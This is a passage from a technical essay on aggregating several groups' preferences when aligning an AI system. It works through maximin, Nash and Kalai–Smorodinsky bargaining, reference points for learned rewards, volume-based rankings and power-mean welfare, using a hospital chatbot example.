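Rawls's difference principle is also narrower than maximin. As *Cultural theory and political philosophy* explains, he put equal basic liberties first and required fair equality of opportunity. The difference principle then allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. He measured advantage by primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, which people need whatever else they want in life. The principle applies to a society's main institutions, not to individual choices such as one between two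 patients.

Disliking every chatbot does not make patients badly off by Rawls's measure. The hospital's table records how much patients like the answers, not their income or opportunities, so it doesn't show which group is the least advantaged. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* applies the difference principle to AI in a sense closer to the original. It recommends that any inequalities in power or wealth that AI systems affect should bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. A developer who maximises the lowest score from several reward models is doing something different, and needs a separate argument for it.

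### Allowing a tolerance

Developers can soften leximin by ignoring small differences. If we treat utilities within 0.1 of each other as equal, (3, 8, 8) beats (3.01, 3.01, 3.01) because the minimums tie and 8 is greater than 3.01. Comparing trained models also requires some tolerance, because their estimated scores almost never tie exactly, and without ties leximin works just like maximin.

But comparing options in pairs with a tolerance can produce cycles. Consider (3, 8), (3.08, 6) and (3.16, 4). The first beats the second and the second beats the third, because in both cases the minimums differ by only 0.08 and count as equal, so the higher second value decides. Yet the third beats the first, because their minimums differ by 0.16, which exceeds the tolerance.

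Setting a floor is safer. The developer finds the maximin value, subtracts the tolerance, and considers only policies that give every party at least that much. Among these, she picks the one with the highest sum. The hospital's maximin value is 4.5. With a tolerance of 0.5, both groups must get at least 4, and the rule selects B. With a tolerance of 2, it selects (8, 2.5), the halfway point between A and B.

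This rule always gives an answer without cycles, and it limits how much the others can lose for a tiny improvement to the worst-off. But the developer has to choose a tolerance, which requires some idea of what a point of utility is worth. A new option that raises the maximin value can also raise the floor and rule out the policy she would otherwise have chosen.

### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

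Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose if they didn't know their own position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this for AI in five online studies. They recruited 2,508 people and kept 2,101 after excluding those who failed a comprehension test.

Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with one field per member and an AI assistant to help. The other three members were bots, although most participants thought they were people. Some fields had many more trees than others, and participants expected a larger bonus for a larger harvest. They chose one of two principles for the assistant, either to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the richer fields, or to help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. In half of the design, participants chose behind the veil,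 before learning which field was theirs, while the control group already knew.

In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely than the control group to choose to help the disadvantaged. For example, an odds ratio of 2.6 means that if 40% of the control group made this choice, 63% of people behind the veil would.

| Study | What was different | People recruited | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
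|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat with a preregistered plan | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time game with an avatar | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the more reliable estimates. In study 5, participants still saw charts of the harvests but no verbal description of the principles. The effect may therefore depend partly on wording such as "most disadvantaged".

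The researchers also tested whether people stood by their choices by giving each participant a new position after the harvest and asking which principle they would choose now. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but now stood to gain from the other principle, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a selfish reason to switch, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept theirs.

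Most participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, although the other principle offered them a higher expected bonus, which counts against Harsanyi's prediction. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the choice mainly to fairness. In study 1, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitude to risk for only 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged will naturally talk about fairness. In study 4, people made the same choice even though they knew no other person would benefit.

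The results also don't show that people accept maximin. Participants could choose only between two principles, and someone who gives the worst-off moderate priority might choose the same one as someone who gives them absolute priority. No participant had to decide whether a gain of 0.01 at the bottom was worth a loss of 5 for everyone else. In earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which Weidinger and colleagues discuss, people tended to favour maximisation with a guaranteed minimum, much like the rule with a floor.

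All participants in the basic study lived in the United Kingdom, and the larger studies recruited by the same criteria. Weidinger and her co-authors told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they would like to see whether the results hold in other cultures and for other uses of AI. Researchers have since repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents in place of people. The agents' judgments could differ from the human participants' and changed with the underlying model and the language of the discussion.

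## What utility is measured from: zero points, units and shares of possible gain

The hospital example has so far assumed that a point of utility is worth the same to both groups and that having no chatbot is worth 0 to each. If a developer measured group 2's utilities on another scale, or from another zero, she would write down different numbers for the same preferences. The rule she uses determines whether she would also choose a different chatbot. In the table below, only group 2's numbers change.

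| Change to group 2's utilities | Sum | Maximin | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | B |
| Multiply by 10 | C | A | B |
| Add 10, but leave the disagreement point at 0 | A | A | A |
| Add 10, and raise group 2's disagreement utility to 10 | A | A | B |

Multiplying group 2's gains by 10 turns the three behaviours into (10, 10), (6, 40) and (4.5, 45). C now has the largest sum, 49.5, because group 2's gains dominate the total. Maximin moves the opposite way and selects A, because group 1 is now never better off than group 2 and A is best for group 1. B still has the largest product, because all three products grow tenfold.

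Adding 10 to group 2's utilities gives (10, 11), (6, 14) and (4.5, 14.5). Every sum rises by 10, so A still has the largest. But the products are now 110, 84 and about 65, so Nash welfare ranks A first instead of B. Nash welfare depends on proportional changes, and moving from B to A now reduces group 2's gain by 21% rather than 75%. If group 2's disagreement point also rises by 10, the gains return to their original values and B ranks first again.

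### What each rule has to know

Only some changes to the utility numbers affect a given rule's result, and a developer needs real information about whatever does affect it. The last row of the next table covers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives every party the same share of its largest possible gain.

| Rule | Comparisons between parties | Reference points | Changes that never affect the choice |
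|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | None | None | Rescaling or shifting any party's utilities |
| Sum | Sizes of gains and losses | None | Adding a different constant for each party |
| Maximin and leximin | Who is worse off | None | Applying one increasing function to everyone's utilities |
| Nash welfare | None | Disagreement point | Rescaling or shifting any party's utilities, with its disagreement utility |
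| Kalai–Smorodinsky | None | Disagreement point and ideal point | The same as for Nash welfare |

Pareto efficiency is the only rule in the table that needs just each party's ranking of the options, but it leaves most choices open. The sum and maximin also need facts about how one party's utility compares with another's. Nash welfare and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead use reference points, which somebody has to choose.

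### Learned rewards have no natural zero

The comparisons people make in RLHF contain less information than most of these rules require. Adding a constant to all of one party's Bradley–Terry rewards changes no prediction, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Averaged over the prompts, the constant adds the same amount to that party's utility under every policy.

The unit of a fitted reward reflects how consistently people choose, which is not the same as how much they care. A gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of choosing the better response. Suppose group 2's annotators are more careful than group 1's, so a utility gap of half a point makes them as consistent as a full point makes the others. Group 2's fitted rewards will then be twice its utilities: 2 for A, 8 for B and 9 for C. B has the highest sum of fitted rewards, at 14, although A has the highest sum of true utilities.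 Nash welfare selects B either way, as long as the developer measures both groups' rewards from the right zero.

Zhong and colleagues had to choose a zero, because the product of the parties' utilities only makes sense if they are all positive. They write party $m$'s reward as

$$R_m(s,a) = \theta_m \cdot \phi(s,a) + C_0,$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response, and $\theta_m$ contains the weights that party $m$ gives to those features. Their assumptions put a limit on how negative the first term can be. They set $C_0$ above that limit, which makes every reward positive. The constant cancels from every comparison, so no amount of comparison data can determine it. Zhong and colleagues remark that different values may lead to different welfare-maximising policies, and that their guarantees hold only for a fixed choice of the constant.

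If the hospital adds a constant $c$ to both groups' utilities but leaves the disagreement point at zero, the product becomes $(10+c)(1+c)$ for A and $(6+c)(4+c)$ for B, so A overtakes B when $c$ is above 14. If the chatbot can mix behaviours, the best policy is all B until $c$ passes 2, then includes more of A as $c$ rises, and is all A once $c$ reaches 26.

A is also the behaviour with the highest sum, and this is no coincidence. When $c$ is much larger than the utilities,

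$$\log(V_m + c) \;\approx\; \log c + \frac{V_m}{c},$$

so maximising the product is almost the same as maximising the sum. A developer who adds a large constant to be on the safe side has nearly gone back to the utilitarian rule, whatever she calls it. This may happen easily in practice, because $C_0$ has to cover the most negative reward that the assumptions allow, which may be far larger than the real differences between responses.

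Adding the same constant to every party's utility doesn't change which option maximin picks. But using one constant for everyone assumes that the parties' zero points already match. In Zhong and colleagues' model, a response whose features were all zero would have the reward $C_0$ for every party. Whether features are zero depends on how a network represents text, so the equal rewards give no reason to think that all parties would be equally well off with such a response.

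A more principled method is to pick a policy $\pi_0$ as the starting point and measure each party's gain as $V_m(\pi) - V_m(\pi_0)$. The unknown constant appears in both terms, so it cancels. The developer then has to defend a choice of policy, which people can discuss, instead of a meaningless number.

### Candidates for the disagreement point

In ordinary negotiations, the disagreement point limits the possible agreements, because nobody will accept less than they would get if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it also affects bargaining strength, since the party with less to gain from an agreement is in a stronger position. Suppose group 2 can phone a pharmacist, which is worth 3 to it, while group 1 has no other source of advice. The disagreement point is then (0, 3), and the product of gains is 6 for B and 6.75 for C, so Nash welfare now selects C, group 2's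 favourite.

Moral theories and training objectives don't negotiate, so the disagreement point can't be defined as what happens if talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat it as a choice, to be made so that the resulting rule gives satisfactory answers. They list several candidates, and developers can add the model they started from. The choice matters in the hospital example, even though the three behaviours and the rule stay the same.

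| Disagreement point | Utilities there | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | (0, 0) | (6, 4) |
| Each group's worst result among A, B and C | (4.5, 1) | (7.25, 3.06) |
| The favourite of a randomly chosen group | (7.25, 2.75) | (7.46, 2.91) |
| A reference model that follows each behaviour a third of the time | (6.83, 3.17) | (6.97, 3.27) |

**An outside default**, such as launching no chatbot, lets each group see what it gains from an agreement, provided the hospital would in fact launch nothing without one. The default also doesn't change when somebody proposes a new behaviour. But it carries existing advantages into the result. In the pharmacist example, group 1 does worse because it has nowhere else to go, which many people would think gives it a stronger claim. The hospital would also have to include "no answer" among the options that annotators compare, because comparisons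 between two chatbot answers don't show how much either is worth relative to no answer.

Using **each party's worst outcome** as the zero point requires no information beyond the utilities, and no party can end up below its own disagreement utility. But a terrible option can change the result even if nobody would choose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who gives out philanthropic grants, is unsure whether animals have moral status, and receives four applications.

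| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the two views equal weight. Without the migraine study, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and Nash welfare selects the disease programme. Adding the study lowers the worst outcome under the first view to −50. Cash transfers now give gains of 60 and 10, with a product of 600, while the disease programme gives gains of 65 and 9, with a product of 585. He therefore switches to cash transfers because of an application that had no chance of being funded. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose taking each party's worst outcome from the Pareto frontier only. This removes the influence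 of dominated options, but an extreme option that is good for one party can still be on the frontier.

**A randomly chosen party's favourite** gives each party influence in proportion to its weight, and any agreement must be at least as good for everyone as a fair lottery. This leaves little to negotiate. In the hospital example, only mixtures of A and B with between 58% and 69% of B are at least as good for both groups as the lottery. The disagreement point is also not well defined when a party has two favourites. Group 1 gets 10 from both A and D, the brusque version of A. If we take D as its favourite, the disagreement point falls to (7.25, 2.5) and the solution moves to about (7.63, 2.78), so group 1 gains because D is worse than A for group 2.

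**The reference model** is the easiest candidate to use with learned rewards because developers already have it, they can estimate every party's reward under it, and the unknown constant cancels. It also guarantees that further training leaves no party worse off according to the reward models. The objection is that it locks in whatever the reference model already does. If that model always follows A, which is Pareto-optimal, no policy can improve on it for both groups, so the chatbot stays at A and group 2 still gets 1 point.

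In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) give two related reasons against using an existing compromise as the baseline when several groups share one predictive model. The distance from the baseline to a group's best result would no longer show how much there was to gain, because it would also reflect earlier modelling choices, and a group that already liked the compromise would have no reason to bargain. They prefer a trivial baseline that ignores all information about the individual, such as predicting the average income for everyone. The closest equivalent for a chatbot might be a model that answers every question with the same refusal.

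Researchers who apply bargaining to training have also taken the disagreement point from the training process itself. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes work by Navon and colleagues that treats each small change to a network's parameters as a bargain among several tasks. The disagreement point is the network with its current parameters, so it moves as the model trains, and the final outcome depends on the path that training takes.

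*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first lets the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, then uses the losses there as the disagreement point and maximises the product of the improvements over that point. This needs no outside reference, but an objective that can do a lot of damage to the others in the competition may start the bargaining with an advantage. When the parties are people, they can also gain by strategically misreporting their fallback.

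### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Nash's solution depends on the utility each party starts with, but not directly on the highest utility each could have reached. Luce and Raiffa objected to this in 1957, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky developed a rival solution from the objection in 1975.

Their solution uses the disagreement point $d$ and the ideal point $z$, each party's best possible result. It gives both parties the same share $\rho$ of their largest possible gain, and makes that share as large as possible:

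$$\frac{V_1(\pi) - d_1}{z_1 - d_1} \;=\; \frac{V_2(\pi) - d_2}{z_2 - d_2} \;=\; \rho.$$

Textbook versions usually find $z$ by considering only outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. For the hospital, $d$ is (0, 0) and $z$ is (10, 4.5). If the chatbot follows B with probability $t$ and A otherwise, the groups get $10-4t$ and $1+3t$. Their shares are equal when

$$\frac{10-4t}{10} = \frac{1+3t}{4.5},$$

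which gives $t = 35/48$, or about 0.73. The solution is therefore 27% A and 73% B. It gives the groups about (7.08, 3.19), which is 71% of each group's best. Multiplying group 2's utilities by 10 would multiply both parts of its fraction by 10 and change nothing.

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept three of Nash's axioms: Pareto optimality, symmetry and invariance to rescaling. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with **individual monotonicity**. Under this axiom, if new options become available but the best that the other party could get stays the same, a party must not end up worse off.

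For two parties, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies all four axioms. We can rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). Let $(\rho, \rho)$ be the point with equal shares on the frontier. The smaller set containing only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), $(\rho, \rho)$ and their mixtures is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require the solution there to be $(\rho, \rho)$. Restoring the rest of the original options doesn't change either party's best result, so by monotonicity each must still get at least $\rho$. But $(\rho, \rho)$ is Pareto-optimal, so no other feasible outcome gives both parties at least $\rho$. The argument assumes that a party can always throw utility away, which makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) feasible.

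The two axioms lead to different results when the options change. Suppose a regulator forbids any policy that gives group 1 more than 7.08. The old Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is still allowed, but the new one is about (6.14, 3.90) because group 1's best has fallen from 10 to 7.08. Both groups now get about 87% of their best. Nash's solution stays at B, as his independence axiom requires.

Nash's solution can instead leave a group worse off when an option is added. Suppose the hospital's engineers develop a new behaviour E, with all the detail and one short warning at the end, worth (8, 3.3). Its product is 26.4, which no mixture of the behaviours exceeds. The Nash choice therefore moves from B to E, and group 2 falls from 4 to 3.3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (7.08, 3.19) to about (7.63, 3.43), so both groups gain.

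Which failure is worse depends partly on what a developer expects to happen. If each new model adds options without changing anyone's best result, monotonicity means that no group has a reason to oppose the new models. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on outcomes that the developer will never choose. In the example with the regulator, lifting the ban raises group 1 from 6.14 to 7.08 at group 2's expense, only because group 1 could in theory have had 10. A defender of Nash's axiom can reasonably object that an outcome nobody will implement should not make group 2 worse off.

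The solution also needs an estimate of the ideal point. A developer can get one with an extra training run for each party, optimizing a model for that party alone and seeing how high its reward goes. The highest learned reward may come from a response that exploits errors in the reward model, which would inflate the party's ideal point and therefore its claim.

With more than two parties, equal shares can be wasteful. In the earlier example, party 1 can get at most 3, party 2 at most 5, and parties 2 and 3 at most 13 between them. The ideal point is (3, 5, 13), and the largest share of it that everyone can have at once is 13/18, or about 72%, which gives them roughly (2.17, 3.61, 9.39). But party 1 could rise to 3 without affecting anyone else.

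Han and colleagues recount how theorists dealt with this. Alvin Roth showed in 1979 that no solution can satisfy all four axioms for more than two parties. In 1983 Haruo Imai proposed applying leximin to the shares. In the example, this keeps parties 2 and 3 at 72% and raises party 1 to 100%, giving (3, 3.61, 9.39). To characterise this refinement, Imai weakened monotonicity to require only that new options not hurt a party if they leave unchanged what the other parties could get among themselves. He also required that removing unused options leave the result unchanged if the ideal point stays the same.

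Measuring utility in shares of possible gain reduces the power of a party that is hard to please. The third group of patients, who get 0.3 from A and 0.2 from B or C, forced maximin to choose A. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome for the first two groups, this third group already gets 76% of its best possible utility, so adding it doesn't change the outcome.

But that result depends on measuring from zero. If we measure from each group's worst result, the 0.1 points between A and the other behaviours become group 3's entire possible gain. The solution for groups 1 and 2 alone would be about (7.48, 2.89). Including group 3 changes it to half A and half C, which lowers groups 1 and 2 to (7.25, 2.75) to raise group 3 from 0.24 to 0.25. Measuring utility as a share of possible gain makes every party's full range equally important, even if a party hardly cares about the outcome.

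### Loss, gain, regret and relative improvement

Han and colleagues show that four existing methods for fair machine learning amount to bargaining solutions. One predictive model serves several groups, and each group's utility is the negative of its average prediction error. The baseline model sets the disagreement point, and the best model for each group alone sets the ideal point. All four methods prioritize the worst-off group, but they differ in how they measure which group is worst off.

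| What the method measures | Objective | Bargaining solution | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | $\max \min_g u_g$ | Rawlsian | (4.5, 4.5) |
| Gain over the baseline | $\max \min_g (u_g - d_g)$ | Egalitarian | (4.5, 4.5) |
| Regret, the shortfall from the group's best | $\min \max_g (z_g - u_g)$ | Equal loss | (8, 2.5) |
| Relative improvement | $\max \min_g \frac{u_g - d_g}{z_g - d_g}$ | Kalai–Smorodinsky | (7.08, 3.19) |

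In the hospital example, loss and gain lead to the same choice because both groups get 0 without a chatbot. Regret is another name for the equally weighted Chebyshev objective. Gain and regret both need a common unit, and Han and colleagues argue that this causes problems when one group's outcomes are much easier to predict than another's.

The paper's main example uses 2018 census survey data to predict the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota from age alone. Compared with predicting the average income for everyone, using age can reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest regret gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, so white workers would be better off if the model ignored age. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gives both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

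To put the figures in a common unit, let the largest possible improvement be 1 for white workers and 10 for non-white workers. Under the regret rule, white workers fall 1.74 short of their best and non-white workers fall 1.8 short, so their regrets are almost equal. Equalising gains would instead serve non-white workers poorly, because white workers can gain at most 1 and the rule would give them nearly all of that.

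Giving each group 57% is not obviously fairer. In the same units, moving from the regret solution to equal shares improves the result for white workers by about 1.3 and worsens it for non-white workers by about 2.5. The model predicts income for both groups, so their errors are already in the same unit. If an error of a given size does the same harm to anyone, a developer has good reason to compare the errors directly. The case for shares is stronger when no common unit exists, as with rewards learned separately from different groups.

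Relative improvement has one clear advantage over regret. If the baseline is itself an available model, no group ends up worse off than under the baseline. This is because the baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero, so the best possible minimum can't be negative.

North Dakota is an extreme case, but unequal predictability is common. Han and colleagues looked at 400 combinations of a state, a way of dividing workers by race or sex, and a single feature such as age or education. The ratio of the two groups' possible improvements ranged from 0.04 to 3.48. It was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27% of cases. In 26%, one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other. Using more features narrowed the gap. With four features instead of age alone, the ratio for race in North Dakota rose from 0.10 to 0.32. In California, the ratio with four features was close to even, at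 1.14.

Dividing by the possible improvement creates a statistical problem when that improvement is small. In Han and colleagues' error bound, the worst group's relative improvement can fall short of the best possible by an amount proportional to the estimation error divided by the smallest possible improvement of any group. A group with little data and little to gain can therefore make the whole result unreliable. Han and colleagues advise practitioners to decide which axioms matter in their setting and use the solution that satisfies them, and they don't claim that relative improvement is always the right criterion.

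For developers of language models, bargaining solutions are fairly ordinary objectives. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the main ones as scalarisations, formulas that combine several rewards into one, with an added reference point. If a reference model is the baseline, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not depend on the zero point or unit of a learned reward, because both cancel when each gain is expressed as a share of the possible gain.

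### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues avoid reference points by using only each party's ranking of the policies. They do this because someone's behaviour can reveal which policies they prefer, but not the scale or zero point of their reward function. Learned rewards have a similar problem.

A voting rule could combine the rankings directly, but the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. Alamdari and colleagues therefore return to their polytope of action frequencies. They score a policy by the share of the polytope's volume that a party likes no better:

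$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\text{volume of policies that give party } i \text{ at most } V_i(\pi)}{\text{volume of all policies}}.$$

If $F_i(\pi)$ is 0.8, a policy drawn at random has an 80% chance of being no better than $\pi$ for party $i$. Rescaling or shifting the party's rewards does not change the order of the policies, so $F_i(\pi)$ stays the same.

In the hospital's triangle, B is better than 27% of the possible mixtures for group 1 and better than 86% for group 2. Alamdari and colleagues' max-quantile rule selects the mixture that makes the lowest of these percentages as high as possible. For the hospital, this is about 21% A and 79% B. It gives the groups utilities of 6.82 and 3.38, and each group prefers it to 54% of the possible mixtures. Adding the percentages instead gives a version of the Borda count, which selects B with a total of 113%, compared with 100% each for A and C. By contrast,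 pooled comparisons from equal numbers of annotators in each group gave all three behaviours the same Borda score.

There is always a policy that every party ranks above at least $1/e$ (about 37%) of all policies, however many parties there are. Alamdari and colleagues prove this with Branko Grünbaum's 1960 theorem that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least $1/e$ of its volume on each side. Each party's preferences define such a cut, so the policy at the centre of mass meets the guarantee for every party.

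An example shows why no higher guarantee is possible. Suppose there are $k$ responses and $k$ parties, and each party objects to a different response. Under any policy, at least one party has a probability of at least $1/k$ of getting the response it objects to. The share of policies that are as bad or worse for that party is at most $(1-1/k)^{k-1}$, which approaches $1/e$ as $k$ grows.

The centre of mass is often a poor choice because it does not depend on what the parties want. The max-quantile rule instead finds the highest target percentage that one policy can reach for every party. For each target it tests, it calculates the return each party needs and uses a linear program to check whether one policy can meet all of these requirements, then raises or lowers the target accordingly. Among the policies that reach the highest target, it picks one with the highest sum of returns, which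 ensures Pareto optimality.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses that can become risky and then suffer an incident. An inspector can visit at most one warehouse at each step. The parties care about different warehouses, and each party's penalties have a random scale. The table shows the results with five parties, one for each warehouse. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the parties' returns after rescaling each party's range to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality in the same rescaled returns, with 0 meaning perfect equality.

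| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Volume version of Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The gaps were smaller with ten parties who each cared about a random set of warehouses. The sum had a Nash welfare of 0.57, compared with 0.65 for max-quantile and 0.68 for Borda.

This comparison favours the volume rules because the researchers applied the sum and leximin to the randomly scaled penalties but judged every rule by the rescaled returns. A developer who rescaled the returns first would probably get much better results from the sum and leximin. If the scales reflected real differences in harm, so that an incident hurt one party four times as much as another, paying more attention to the party hurt more would not be a mistake.

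Volume also depends on an arbitrary choice, which is how the developer lists the options. Suppose the hospital adds an exact copy of A to its list of behaviours. Nobody's preferences have changed and no new outcome is possible, but a random policy now follows A or its copy half the time on average. Group 1 therefore finds fewer random policies worse than any given compromise, and group 2 finds more. The max-quantile compromise, which balances these percentages, moves from (6.82, 3.38) to about (7.75, 2.69).

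The simulation had 243 states and six actions, and Alamdari and colleagues say that handling more than thousands of parties, states and actions will need better algorithms. A language model can choose among an enormous number of responses, many of them the same answer in different words. A developer would have to decide which responses count as different before using volumes.

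## Power means: the family between the sum and the minimum

The sum, Nash welfare and the minimum all belong to one family of welfare functions, the power means. For $M$ parties with positive utilities $u_1, \dots, u_M$, the power mean with parameter $p$ is

$$W_p(u) = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks policies as the equal-weight sum does. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, but as $p$ approaches 0 its value approaches the geometric mean, which ranks policies as Nash welfare does. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, the value approaches the minimum utility.

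| $p$ | Name | A (10, 1) | B (6, 4) | C (4.5, 4.5) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 5.50 | 5.00 | 4.50 | A |
| 0.5 | | 4.33 | 4.95 | 4.50 | B |
| 0 | Geometric mean (Nash welfare) | 3.16 | 4.90 | 4.50 | B |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.82 | 4.80 | 4.50 | B |
| −5 | | 1.15 | 4.48 | 4.50 | C |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 | C |

The scores are in the same units as the utilities. With $p = -1$, for example, B is as good as giving both groups 4.80. The score of an unequal outcome falls as $p$ falls, and A's score falls faster than B's because A is more unequal.

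### The axioms, and the parameter called alpha

Suppose a ranking of utility vectors is continuous and satisfies three of the axioms behind leximin: strong Pareto, anonymity and separability. Suppose also that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. Then, by the Debreu–Gorman theorem, the ranking agrees with a sum of powers or logarithms of the utilities.

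With three or more parties, separability makes welfare a sum of the form $\sum_i f(u_i)$. We would trade party 1's utility against party 2's at the rate $f'(u_1)/f'(u_2)$. If multiplying all utilities by the same positive constant doesn't change how outcomes are ranked, this rate can depend only on the ratio $u_1/u_2$. $f'(x)$ must therefore be proportional to $x^{p-1}$ for some $p$, so $f$ is a power or a logarithm.

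*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) adds two axioms that turn this sum into the power mean: doubling every utility doubles welfare, and welfare is 1 when everyone has 1. Another axiom, the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, limits $p$ to 1 or less. It requires that moving utility from a better-off party to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, never lowers welfare. For instance, moving one point turns (8, 2) into (7, 3). The average stays the same and the product rises from 16 to 21, but the sum of squares, which corresponds to $p = 2$, falls from 68 to 58.

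*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) gives a stricter version of the principle, in which the transfer must raise welfare. This excludes the plain sum too. However, *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) proposes welfare functions that sometimes violate the principle, and argues that a function that isn't meant to measure equality need not satisfy it.

The minimum also fails some of the axioms, including strong Pareto. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) explains that researchers usually accept it anyway because it is a limit of functions that satisfy those axioms.

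The scale axiom is weaker than Nash's, which requires the ranking to stay the same even when each party's utility is rescaled by a different factor. Only $p = 0$ satisfies Nash's axiom, so for any other $p$ a developer needs to measure the parties' utilities in a common unit.

Engineers who share out network capacity use the same family under the name α-fairness. They add up the following function over all users:

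$$U_\alpha(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha \neq 1 \\[2mm] \log x & \alpha = 1. \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 1 - p$, this total ranks outcomes exactly as the power mean does. Setting $\alpha = 0$ therefore gives the sum, $\alpha = 1$ gives Nash welfare, and the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity gives maximin. *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness* (2012) credits the weighted version to Mo and Walrand, and lists $\alpha = 2$, with suitable weights, as the kind of fairness produced by TCP, the internet's main transport protocol. Machine-learning papers use both parameters. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, uses $\alpha$ to train several agents towards a fair objective. Readers have to check which parameter a paper uses, because a higher $\alpha$ gives more priority to the worst-off and a higher $p$ gives less. The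 total and the power mean also give different scores. At $\alpha = 2$, B has a total of about −0.42, which is harder to interpret than its power mean of 4.80.

Power means with $p$ below 1 generally need positive utilities, and those with $p$ at or below 0 are unstable when a utility is near zero. If group 1 has utility 10 and a developer estimates group 2's utility as 0.04 when it is really 0.01, her estimate of the geometric mean is twice the true value. Cousins therefore recommends taking a power mean of losses, with $p$ at least 1, and minimising it. These means range from the average loss at $p = 1$ to the largest loss as $p$ goes to infinity. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the developer has 1,000 examples from each of two groups, her estimate of the power mean is within about 0.047 of the true value with 95% probability, for any $p$ of at least 1. Except at the average and the maximum,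 minimising a power mean of losses is not equivalent to maximising a power mean of utilities.

### What a point is worth to each party

If party $i$'s utility rises slightly, the power mean rises at the rate

$$\frac{\partial W_p}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{M}\, W_p^{\,1-p}\, u_i^{\,p-1}.$$

Only the last factor differs between parties, so each party's weight at the margin is proportional to $u_i^{\,p-1}$. The weights are equal at $p = 1$ and proportional to $1/u_i$ at $p = 0, as in Nash welfare. A party with half as much utility as another has $2^{1-p}$ times the other's weight, which is 2 times at $p = 0$, 4 times at $p = -1$ and 64 times at $p = -5$.

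Training on a power mean is therefore like training on a weighted sum whose weights keep changing. The developer measures each party's utility $u_i$, sets that party's weight to $u_i^{\,p-1}$, trains briefly on the weighted sum, and repeats.

She must not train too far between updates. Suppose the hospital wants $p = 0$ and starts with equal weights, which select A. At A the weights become 1/10 and 1, which select C. At C the weights are equal again, so the chatbot returns to A and keeps alternating between the two, never reaching B. Mixing a shrinking share of each new choice into the old policy works better. The share is one half for the first update, one third for the second, one quarter for the third, and so on. If she starts from A, the first update mixes in C and every later update mixes in B, so the mixture approaches B.

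*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns the objectives' weights during training. It uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour and maximises an α-fair total of the objectives' expected returns, with a penalty for departing from that behaviour. It needs one extra number per objective, which at the optimum equals that objective's marginal weight.

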